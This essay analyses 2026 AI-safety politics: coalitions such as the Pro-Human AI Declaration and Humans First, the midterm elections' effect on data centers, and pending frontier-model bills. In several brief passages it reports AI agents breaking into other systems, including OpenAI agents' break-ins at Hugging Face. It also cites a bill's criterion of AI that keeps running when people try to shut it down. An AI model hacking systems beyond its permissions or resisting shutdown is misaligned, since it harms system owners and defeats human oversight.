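
The opponents of preemption never needed a common program, but the Future of Life Institute tried to write one. It invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen 2026), a report for The Verge. (Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, while the institute's copy of the declaration gives January 26 to 28.) The guests learned who else was coming only when they walked into the room. They included church leaders, union officials, people who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and allies of Trump.

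The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that corporate interests ended up dominating other conferences. This was a big change from 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the institute's earlier AI principles.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the institute published on March 4, contains 33 principles under five headings. A few examples show how much ground they cover:

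- Keeping humans in charge: no superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled and the public strongly supports it.
- Avoiding concentration of power: no AI monopolies, and no government bailouts for AI companies.
- Protecting the human experience: tests of chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts before release.
- Human agency and liberty: no legal personhood for AI, and control for people over their personal data.
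- Responsibility and accountability: liability for developers, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

At least 94 percent of those at the meeting approved each item. By November more than 900 people and 313 organizations had signed. The signers include Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union and Public Citizen. Ben Cumming of the institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had put such people on the same side, though the newspaper adds that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

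Meredith Whittaker has argued that fear of a threat to everyone leads people to slight those AI already harms, yet she signed a declaration that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Supporters of agreement on measures would hope for signatures like hers, but signing commits her to rather little, because signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation helped draft the declaration, but when a moratorium bill required her to take a definite position, she deferred to the AFL-CIO.

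The declaration doesn't mention data centers, electricity, water, copyright or collective bargaining. Neither the institute nor Nguyen says whether the drafters left these out to win signers. It would have been a sensible choice, since a line in favor of a moratorium would have put off the building trades and a line against one would have put off environmental groups. On unions, the gap was large enough that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached a statement of its own. It supports the spirit of the five headings and then adds eight demands, starting with stronger labor rights and collective bargaining. (The institute at first listed the AFL-CIO itself as a signatory and had to correct this.)

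Extinction risk stayed in this text, although Leicht expects it to drop out of anything a broad alliance writes. The principles on superintelligence, off-switches and independent oversight are about as strong as anything safety groups have asked for. But a safety group chose the guests, ran the workshops and published the result, and nobody had to make a sacrifice or give up a demand. A congressional committee would be a less favorable setting.

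In February, the institute had already launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, which was running in five states when the declaration came out, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). As a charity, the institute can't support candidates, so it can't reward or punish legislators at elections. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures may well help families, but they don't affect the training of frontier AI models.

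### Marches and attacks

PauseAI UK had a more modest plan for its February march through London with Pull the Plug. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, kept the two groups' names, sign-up pages and demands separate, so that people who signed up with PauseAI UK were joining only a campaign to slow frontier development. He found Pull the Plug's organizers sincere and good to work with.

Pull the Plug demanded binding citizens' assemblies on AI, paid for by the British government, in which a small group of ordinary people hears from experts at length and then decides. One reader of Miller's announcement thought this would probably be a disaster, given how wrong much of the public has been about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that the members are paid to study a subject in depth, and that this seems to work well. The reply may be right about the quality of the decisions, but Pull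 the Plug's demand still differed in kind from PauseAI's. PauseAI wants a pause, and an assembly could hear all the evidence and decide against one.

The arrangement protected PauseAI UK's message on the day of the march. It could not stop the group's partner from publishing an article in October that dismissed warnings of extinction, and it was not meant to. Because the two groups had only shared a march, they had no joint statement to withdraw or joint budget to divide.

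The London march drew about a hundred more people than the March 21 march in San Francisco, where no such partner organization backed the message. The gap is too small, and the cities are too different, to show how many people a partner adds.

PauseAI has lost some of its more impatient members because it bans direct action. According to UnHerd (2026), two activists who met through the group wanted to use civil resistance and founded Stop AI. One of them left Stop AI as well in August 2025, amid internal disputes.

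In April 2026, people outside the leadership of any of these groups carried out violent attacks. Someone firebombed Sam Altman's home, and within days two other people shot at his door. In Indiana, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Most prominent safety advocates, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks on him, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). Opponents of data centers were in a harder position after the Indiana shooting because nobody can speak for all of their hundreds of separate local groups.

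### Humans First

Humans First was the most ambitious of these alliances, a single organization with a left-wing and a right-wing branch. It appeared in public at the end of February 2026 and had held nine town halls by late March, the first in Florida. In its main campaign, it asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors.

Spitfire News attended the meeting in New York, where the three organizers who spoke all had left-wing backgrounds. Joe Allen, Bannon's former colleague, sat at the back. Almost everyone raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance. Yet the group was campaigning for a Florida bill that would stop children from using AI companions without a parent's permission, and Spitfire News expects such a rule to require identity checks on adults too. The organizers mentioned the bill only briefly, in answer to questions.

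About half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay describing the group as a front for effective altruists, and Elon Musk soon spread it further. Sacks's post had more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, while about 75 people attended the meeting. The joint organization ended a month later. Humans First became a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint effort had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and the right work in completely different ways and even use different vocabulary.

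Kremer's explanation is plausible, but she had reasons to prefer it. A group that wanted influence with a Republican White House would have found left-wing partners inconvenient, especially after one of the president's advisers publicly attacked it. The available accounts don't show how much each of these mattered.

The essay, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, appears to be *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier. Its central facts are correct. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, and the center had received more than $12 million from a funder backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruist causes. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organizers, confirmed to NBC News that the center had incubated the group and lent it money to start. The Dossier adds that the group's website did not mention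 its founders and that its early Instagram posts mostly showed staff from allied organizations.

Some of the remaining charges are much weaker. The Dossier calls the group a "censorship vehicle", but it gives no example of speech Humans First has tried to suppress. It also wrongly lists the AFL-CIO as a signatory of the declaration, the same mistake the Future of Life Institute had to correct. Organizers told reporters about the center's role when asked, which people running a secret operation presumably wouldn't do. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a dupe. Kremer said that the group had become independent before she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he had given the center nothing for several years. Even Schachtel accepts that Bannon's and Beck's distrust of AI may be genuine.

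Safety advocates founded and financed Humans First, which presented itself as a movement of everyday people, so the charge of astroturfing was partly fair in the group's first weeks. They could have weakened the charge by naming the founders on the website from the start, but they could not have avoided it entirely. In November 2025, months before Humans First held its first meeting, Sacks had already blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025).

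In May, after the split, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the conservative organization's letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Safety advocates might not have expected the organization to make this request, which is one of their central demands, and it came from people Trump might listen to. Some journalists still missed the demand. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* describes the letter as an appeal to slow data center construction, just before quoting a sentence from it about vetting frontier models.

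Humans First then turned to data centers, which were drawing crowds. It planned protests for July 18 in at least 125 places, up from the 13 or so it had first announced. According to The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026), organizers wanted an open planning process, protection for water and health, benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and penalties for developers who break promises. None of these demands concerns what happens inside a model. Kremer still cared about catastrophe, having said that AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet", but she led with the demands that would attract protesters. Supporters of a broad coalition recommend this approach, and the result looked much like the drift that Leicht predicts.

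That week the investor Marc Andreessen amplified a new version of the accusation, a claim that Humans First was really a socialist outfit. The New Republic answered that a few safety advocates had started a group and handed it over to conservatives, which "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit". That describes the handover fairly but omits what the founders failed to disclose. The protests are hard to explain as the work of a few paid staff, since their organizers included a left-leaning Californian worried about the Colorado River and a Texan who had never organized anything before.

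Kremer and some of the other organizers opposed data center moratoriums like New York's. Data center opponents who wanted a moratorium could join a rival day of action two weeks later. Broze announced it in *Reclaim Our Future*, demanding local moratoriums and commenting on movements that speak only to conservatives or only to liberals. The organizers of both national protests agreed that data centers were being built too carelessly, but the protests had different positions on whether to stop building them.

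### Candidates and campaign money

Elections strained these alliances in a way that bills had not. In North Carolina, funders aligned with AI safety supported Representative Valerie Foushee in a Democratic primary against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the California safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, formerly Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff.

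Groups that agree only on particular measures can work together on one bill and oppose each other on the next. They may find it harder to agree on a candidate, who will vote on every issue if elected. A safety donor who prefers a legislator with a record on frontier models may have to oppose a candidate the left prefers for her views on corporate power. In North Carolina, this meant spending against an ally of Senator Sanders, who talks about extinction more openly than almost anyone else in Congress. His supporters could reasonably question whether they had gained anything by taking up the issue.

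The source of the money is a separate problem. Humans First's pledge asked candidates to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic. Safety advocates who regard Anthropic's political spending as help would therefore be asking candidates to accept money that some of the advocates' own allies had asked them to refuse. Humans First's position was consistent, since a company that funds a law's supporters may expect a say in the law. But a safety group that gives up such money has much less to spend against OpenAI's investors.

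### What held and what split

| Alliance | Basis of agreement | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents of preemption | Keep Congress from overriding state AI laws | No federal ban enacted; members differ on what to leave to Washington |
| Signers of the declaration | The spirit of 33 principles | Still gaining signatures; divided on moratoriums |
| PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | One march, with separate demands | Completed; public disagreement about extinction |
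| Humans First, left and right | Public control over AI companies | Left-wing branch dropped after about two months |
| Safety donors and Sanders's allies | Some shared support for AI rules | Opposite sides in a congressional primary |

The looser alliances lasted longer, which fits tentative findings from research on earlier coalitions. But their members could oppose preemption without choosing a leader or sharing a budget, so the alliances' survival is weaker evidence of real agreement than it may seem.

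Disputes about moratoriums, party loyalty and whose money to take did more damage than disbelief in extinction, which seldom divided people. The closest example of such a division is Pull the Plug's article, which appeared eight months after the march. A safety advocate who wants to know whether an alliance will last should perhaps ask more about whom the allies will support in the next primary and less about what they think of superintelligence.

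The alliance against preemption has not yet been tested by an offer of much stronger federal rules on frontier models in exchange for a real override of state laws. At least one safety group thought the June draft as a whole did too little about advanced AI, and Trahan's new outline would let stricter state laws stand. If Obernolte or the Senate insisted on such a trade, safety advocates would have to decide whether to accept it, knowing that the unions and consumer groups who stood with them in 2025 would lose their state laws.

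## What the 2026 elections did for AI safety law

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which many of them attacked data centers. The midterms were the largest test so far of whether votes cast over data centers lead to rules on frontier models. A month later, President Trump signed a law that requires new data centers to cover the cost of their power and makes them quicker to build. No federal bill on frontier models had become law by early December, although several had better prospects than before the vote.

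### How far data centers decided the vote

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, 30 governors, and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats led the national House vote by 14.2 points, according to The Big Picture's *Elections Have Consequences*.

Data centers were a prominent issue in several of the upsets. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after dismissing his freeze on permits as a pause "in name only". Reports differ on what she would do instead. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say she promised a moratorium. The Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) says she would block a permit if the project was a bad deal for Texans or if residents had no say. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won Jon Husted's Senate seat by blaming him for developers' tax breaks, and Amy Acton became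 governor after promising to block data centers that did not meet certain standards. Georgia also elected a Democratic governor, ending a long period of Republican control.

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. Democrats would therefore have spent about $285 million or more, but Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers. The larger figure may include advertisements that mentioned data centers only in passing.

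Reporters also gave different totals for local ballot measures, mainly because they counted on different days. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported 38 approved restrictions as of the afternoon of November 4. Three days later, the polling firm Redbud Consulting had complete results for 45 of the 47 referendums it was tracking, and restrictions had won in 44 of them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) later gave a figure of "over 40", which fits that count. These were the only votes on data centers alone, but they took place where opponents were organized enough to get a question on the ballot. Towns also have no power to require tests of AI models, even if they can refuse building permits.

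For Congress, the best evidence is an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. The Associated Press also found that about a quarter of voters called them "crucial", but far more said that corruption and the cost of living were highly important. It concluded that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Accounts differ on whether the NBC question asked about data centers or "AI and data centers". If it asked about both, the 56 percent could include people who were worried about AI and had no opinion on data centers.

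A rough calculation shows how much the issue might have mattered. Suppose one in ten of the voters who called data centers crucial would otherwise have voted Republican. (That share is invented, since nobody has measured it.) They would make up 2.3 percent of all voters. Because each switched vote also takes one from the other party, the Democrats' lead without them would have been 4.6 points smaller, at 9.6 points. Democrats would very probably still have won the House, but they might have lost a few close Senate races. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for blocking a vote, so Democrats need four Republicans with their 56 seats and would have needed seven with 53.

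Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and the economy, and that calling it a data center election was "wish-casting". His group has reason to want this to be true, but the Texas result gives his view some support. Abbott and the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, had turned against data centers before the vote, and both lost. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott might have done better if he had opposed them earlier and more strongly, but doubted that he would have won.

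### What the winners promised

Most of the winners' promises would not affect frontier models. Data Center Watch, run by the consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 winning governors it tracked supported stronger regulation of data centers, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, endorsed a moratorium under pressure from his Republican opponent. He told the Associated Press that he was considering disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers. James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, had proposed ending state tax breaks and letting communities decide whether to accept a data center, according to The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*.

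When candidates did talk about AI itself, they mostly talked about jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). One exception was Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who used his victory speech to accuse technology executives of digging bunkers for themselves while building AI that "risks human extinction", according to McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*. Another was Manny Rutinel, who won a swing House seat in Colorado after making his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

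Two winners in Michigan are more relevant to the test. William Lawrence built his House campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate, supports a moratorium on data centers until federal protections are in place. He also wants an independent AI safety agency, a ban on superintelligence, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors.

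Candidates like these can turn votes over data centers into votes for safety rules even if no voter's opinion of frontier models changes. Someone who chose Lawrence because of a nearby data center also elected a congressman who wants a pause. Supporters of a broad coalition have paid more attention to changing voters' minds, but recruiting candidates who hold both positions may be easier. But those voters will judge Lawrence on data centers. If the industry or his party's leaders press him to drop the pause, few of them are likely to object.

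Representative Lori Trahan (2026) goes further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. She argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She has an interest in this reading because she co-authored the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill on frontier models. The polls show that many voters want such rules, but not that they voted on that basis.

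Some voters evidently connect the subjects. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a congressional candidate in southern Virginia recalls that a third of the questions at one town hall were about AI, or more than half counting data centers. A 73-year-old watermelon grower complained to him about the cost of fertilizer and diesel, then asked about "these rogue bots", which he thought "might just kill us all". The story comes from a candidate who had long wanted to talk about AI. The grower's fear also seems to have come from news of AI agents breaking into other systems, since he didn't mention a data center.

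### The parties on safety and data centers

Some safety advocates feared that the data center backlash would make AI regulation a partisan issue. Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. Republicans average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages are close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

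Politicians are divided over data centers, but majorities of voters in both red and blue states oppose having one where they live. Trump's position may explain much of the division among politicians, since he wrote in August that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

If hostility to data centers had already made safety a left-wing cause in Congress, one would expect the parties to differ on safety as well. The scores are therefore weak evidence that this has not happened. An average can hide a split within a party, because a party whose members all score 3 has the same average as one divided equally between 1 and 5. Congress has also held few votes on frontier models, so the safety scores probably depend heavily on statements, which carry little political risk. Newsweek rated the members of the old Congress. A party that has supported safety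 rules in general may divide over a particular bill once its leaders have to bring it to a vote.

Newsweek also used the scorecard to argue that boosters were the likeliest to lose, which its figures don't establish. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated the day after the election, 13 were boosters. But if about the same share of all House Republicans were boosters, they lost no more often than their colleagues. (Newsweek also gives two of five defeated senators as 60 percent.)

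Republican support for safety rules has produced some bipartisan work. In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and one of its three chairs is a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More than two dozen members have joined, and they plan to help write AI bills and respond when AI systems malfunction. Sponsors would have trouble keeping the support of members like Moran if a bill combined model testing with limits on data centers.

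### The first law after the vote

Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act within a month of the November 3 election. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance the bill and passed it on November 19. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) gives the final Senate vote as 62 to 33, with 15 Democrats in favor. The House approved it by 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later.

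The act speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, power plants and other large projects. It leaves less time for environmental lawsuits, limits who can bring them and makes it harder for courts to block construction. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) explains that, in return, new data centers must have plans to pay for the electricity demand they add or build their own power supply. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) calls the act "very much a data center bill" even though its text is mostly about energy, because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

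Most environmental groups opposed the act. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council said critics and supporters agreed on some goals, including building power lines faster and shifting more transmission costs to data centers. She estimated that these made up about a quarter of the bill, according to KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Senator Ed Markey called the bill a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data center permits and voted against it.

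The election did not cause this law, which its sponsors introduced in September. The outgoing Congress passed it when many expected a similar bill to have less chance under Democratic control. Most House Democrats voted against it, but 46 House Democrats and 15 Democratic senators helped pass it, which sped up data center construction within a month of their party campaigning against data centers.

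The act closely resembles the side payments that have broken up earlier coalitions. The retired electrician in Michigan gets some protection for his power bill, but if he also objects to the noise, he may find it harder to stop the project. The computer scientist in Montreal gets nothing, and companies may get their chips running sooner. Masley feared that politicians would take credit for this sort of measure, though there is no sign that it displaced a frontier bill.

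The greater loss for safety advocates may be bargaining power. Companies prize an early start, so a federal promise of faster permits was worth a great deal to them. Congress could have asked for outside audits of frontier models in exchange, but instead it asked for payment for electricity, which voters had complained about.

### OpenAI's promises to communities

On November 5, two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked federal, state and local officials for "clear rules for how the industry builds". In the passage the Associated Press quotes, the company said these rules should encourage responsible investment, protect residents and ensure that the benefits are widely shared. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, likewise said that developers had to keep trying to earn trust. Its representative, Dan Diorio,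 warned that moratoriums would cost communities tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

Rules for how companies build data centers can leave AI models unregulated. A company could pay for its power, recycle its water and quiet its fans, and still train any model it liked. Promises to take these steps might also settle a good part of the local opposition, as GoodPower's experiment with rate guarantees suggests.

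OpenAI's commitments are unlikely to end all of the opposition to data centers. They are voluntary, so residents who distrust the company have little reason to rely on them. OpenAI made them while the lobbying group it had just helped form was working to stop states from blocking data centers. Better-run data centers also wouldn't satisfy opponents who dislike AI itself, such as those who pushed through the ban in Holyoke.

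If the promises do work, people with grievances about money are the most likely to leave the opposition. The remaining opponents would be fewer but perhaps closer to safety advocates in their views. That would help a campaign for a pause, which needs committed people, more than an audit law, which needs ordinary legislators to feel some pressure from constituents.

### Bills on frontier models

The table compares the permitting law with the main federal proposals. Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

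| Measure | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Faster permits; data centers cover the power demand they add | Law since December 3 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centers pay for their own grid upgrades | Did not pass |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders for frontier developers | Pending; Trahan is rewriting it |
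| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause until a new agency exists | Pending |
| Human Control Over AI Act | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Planned |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | No new AI data centers until Congress passes a list of laws | Pending, with little support |

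The FRONTIER Act is the most moderate of the bills on models, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill has 11 cosponsors from both parties. Trahan may go ahead with her stricter version even if the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, never accepts it.

Some of the bolder bills raise problems of definition. The superintelligence ban lists several criteria, among them the ability to speed up AI research, to break into protected systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models have arguably already done the first two to some degree. The ban could cover systems already on sale if meeting one criterion were enough, but it might exempt a dangerous system that missed one if all were required. Representative Ro Khanna's planned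 bill would also punish employees who disable safeguards.

Outside Congress, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December to halt all frontier development, with a budget of at least $1 million. The group modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, a discouraging precedent because that campaign won so little. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, wants a pause so that Congress has time to write good laws.

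On December 4, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas might reach a final bill. Members had not agreed whether federal rules should override state laws or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. The permitting law had a final text and the backing of a coalition of energy companies, technology companies and unions. Mandatory testing has strong support in the polls, but none of the frontier bills yet had both a final text and such a coalition.

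### The backlash, the break-ins and the companies

The push for safety law in Congress has at least three possible causes: the backlash against data centers, the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, and developers' own warnings and requests for rules. All three grew stronger in the same months, so their effects are hard to separate, though the state laws signed before the election provide a little evidence.

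California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, when Heatmap's most recent poll found Americans almost evenly divided over a local data center. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The backlash was still growing, so it can't have had much influence on either law, and the break-ins at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had none because they didn't happen until July 2026. Illinois had its audit law by August 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

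Safety advocates could therefore win some rules without a mass movement. But none of these laws requires government approval before a model's release, and California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. If public anger makes a difference, it should be to measures that go further than the state laws, such as emergency powers, approval before release or a pause.

Measures like these did appear in Congress in 2026, but the break-ins and warnings offer a simpler explanation for many of them than disputes over water or power bills do. In September, Democrats called loudly for regulation after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Their calls grew more urgent when the company said it had stopped attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill is called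 the Stop Rogue AI Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make developers and operators liable when their agents hack other systems. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

The break-ins can't explain everything either. Trahan and Obernolte released their first draft in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and Sanders proposed his moratorium in March. But later events probably made more legislators willing to consider these proposals.

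Developers' requests seem to matter most for moderate bills. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, met Obernolte and, by Obernolte's account, asked "how he could be helpful". The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that Leading the Future, the industry-funded political network, praised the lawmakers who wrote the FRONTIER Act for working across party lines but did not endorse the bill. The heads of six technology companies also signed an accord with Trump that month, but it is voluntary and relies largely on auditors. Companies that want one predictable federal law have reason to help write a mild one. Their requests don't explain bans on superintelligence, which several of them say they are trying to build.

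The backlash may have helped less directly, by making politicians less afraid of industry money. A political committee closely tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". But that was one race in a very good year for Democrats. Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, fought each other in the primaries but mostly stayed out of the general election. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his congressional primary after Leading the Future and its allies spent more than $8 million against him. Democrats in safe seats fear the primary more than the general election, so Bores's defeat may influence them more than Graham's.

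Nat Purser, who now works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because people had become more engaged and several states had passed laws. That seems a fair judgment of the backlash's role if "engaged" includes people who were alarmed by the break-ins but never went to a zoning meeting.

### The president's signature

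Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, made one of the most optimistic forecasts the day after the election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a frontier bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws. He makes this forecast even though he says 2026 was not "the AI election", because AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races.

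In April, Hashim had described safety as a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. His forecast could hold even if that is still true, because it depends on large Democratic majorities, on Republicans who feel freer to defy Trump after a bad defeat, and on companies that expect a Democratic president in 2028 and so soften their opposition. If he is right, safety advocates would gain from an election decided mostly by other issues.

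Trump would still have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks Trump might, because he hates losing and could blame the advisers who told him to side with the industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Democrats would therefore need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The signs from the White House in early December were not encouraging. Trump praised bipartisanship when he signed the permitting act, but that act helps companies build. He has resisted rules that might hold the industry back and has encouraged it to police itself. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute expects the veto threat to favor light regulation, which he would welcome. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says Democrats could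 attach AI rules to a spending or defense bill that the president needs, and gives the best odds to children's online safety and chip export controls, which have support in both parties. On this evidence, Hashim's bill could well pass the House in early 2027, but it looks less likely than not to become law by spring.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, worries about what Democrats will do with their majority. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes his warning. He thinks data center restrictions would mostly "buy time", since companies can build elsewhere, and he compares the moment with the years after 2016, when public anger at social media companies never led to meaningful regulation by Congress. He names three mistakes to avoid:

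- having no coherent goal, because nobody agrees on what "safe" AI means
- having no second plan if a filibuster or a veto stops the first
- working in silos, with local data center groups, parents of children harmed by chatbots and safety committees rarely talking to each other

The comparison with social media slightly understates the prospects for safety law, because three states already have rules for frontier models, but it is more convincing when applied to Congress. Politicians of both parties now regret the failure to regulate social media, but according to Semafor's *Politicians couldn't keep kids off social media. They'll try again with AI*, they increasingly favor limits on how children use AI as the remedy. Such limits could pass with large majorities without changing how frontier models are trained.

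Democrats can do some things without the president. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) lists hearings, subpoenas and control over agencies' money. Democrats can also refuse to pass a federal override of state AI laws. This may be the elections' most dependable effect on AI safety law, because Democrats don't need to assemble a new majority for any particular rule. Congress is now much less likely to override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, though the Justice Department's task force can still challenge them in court.
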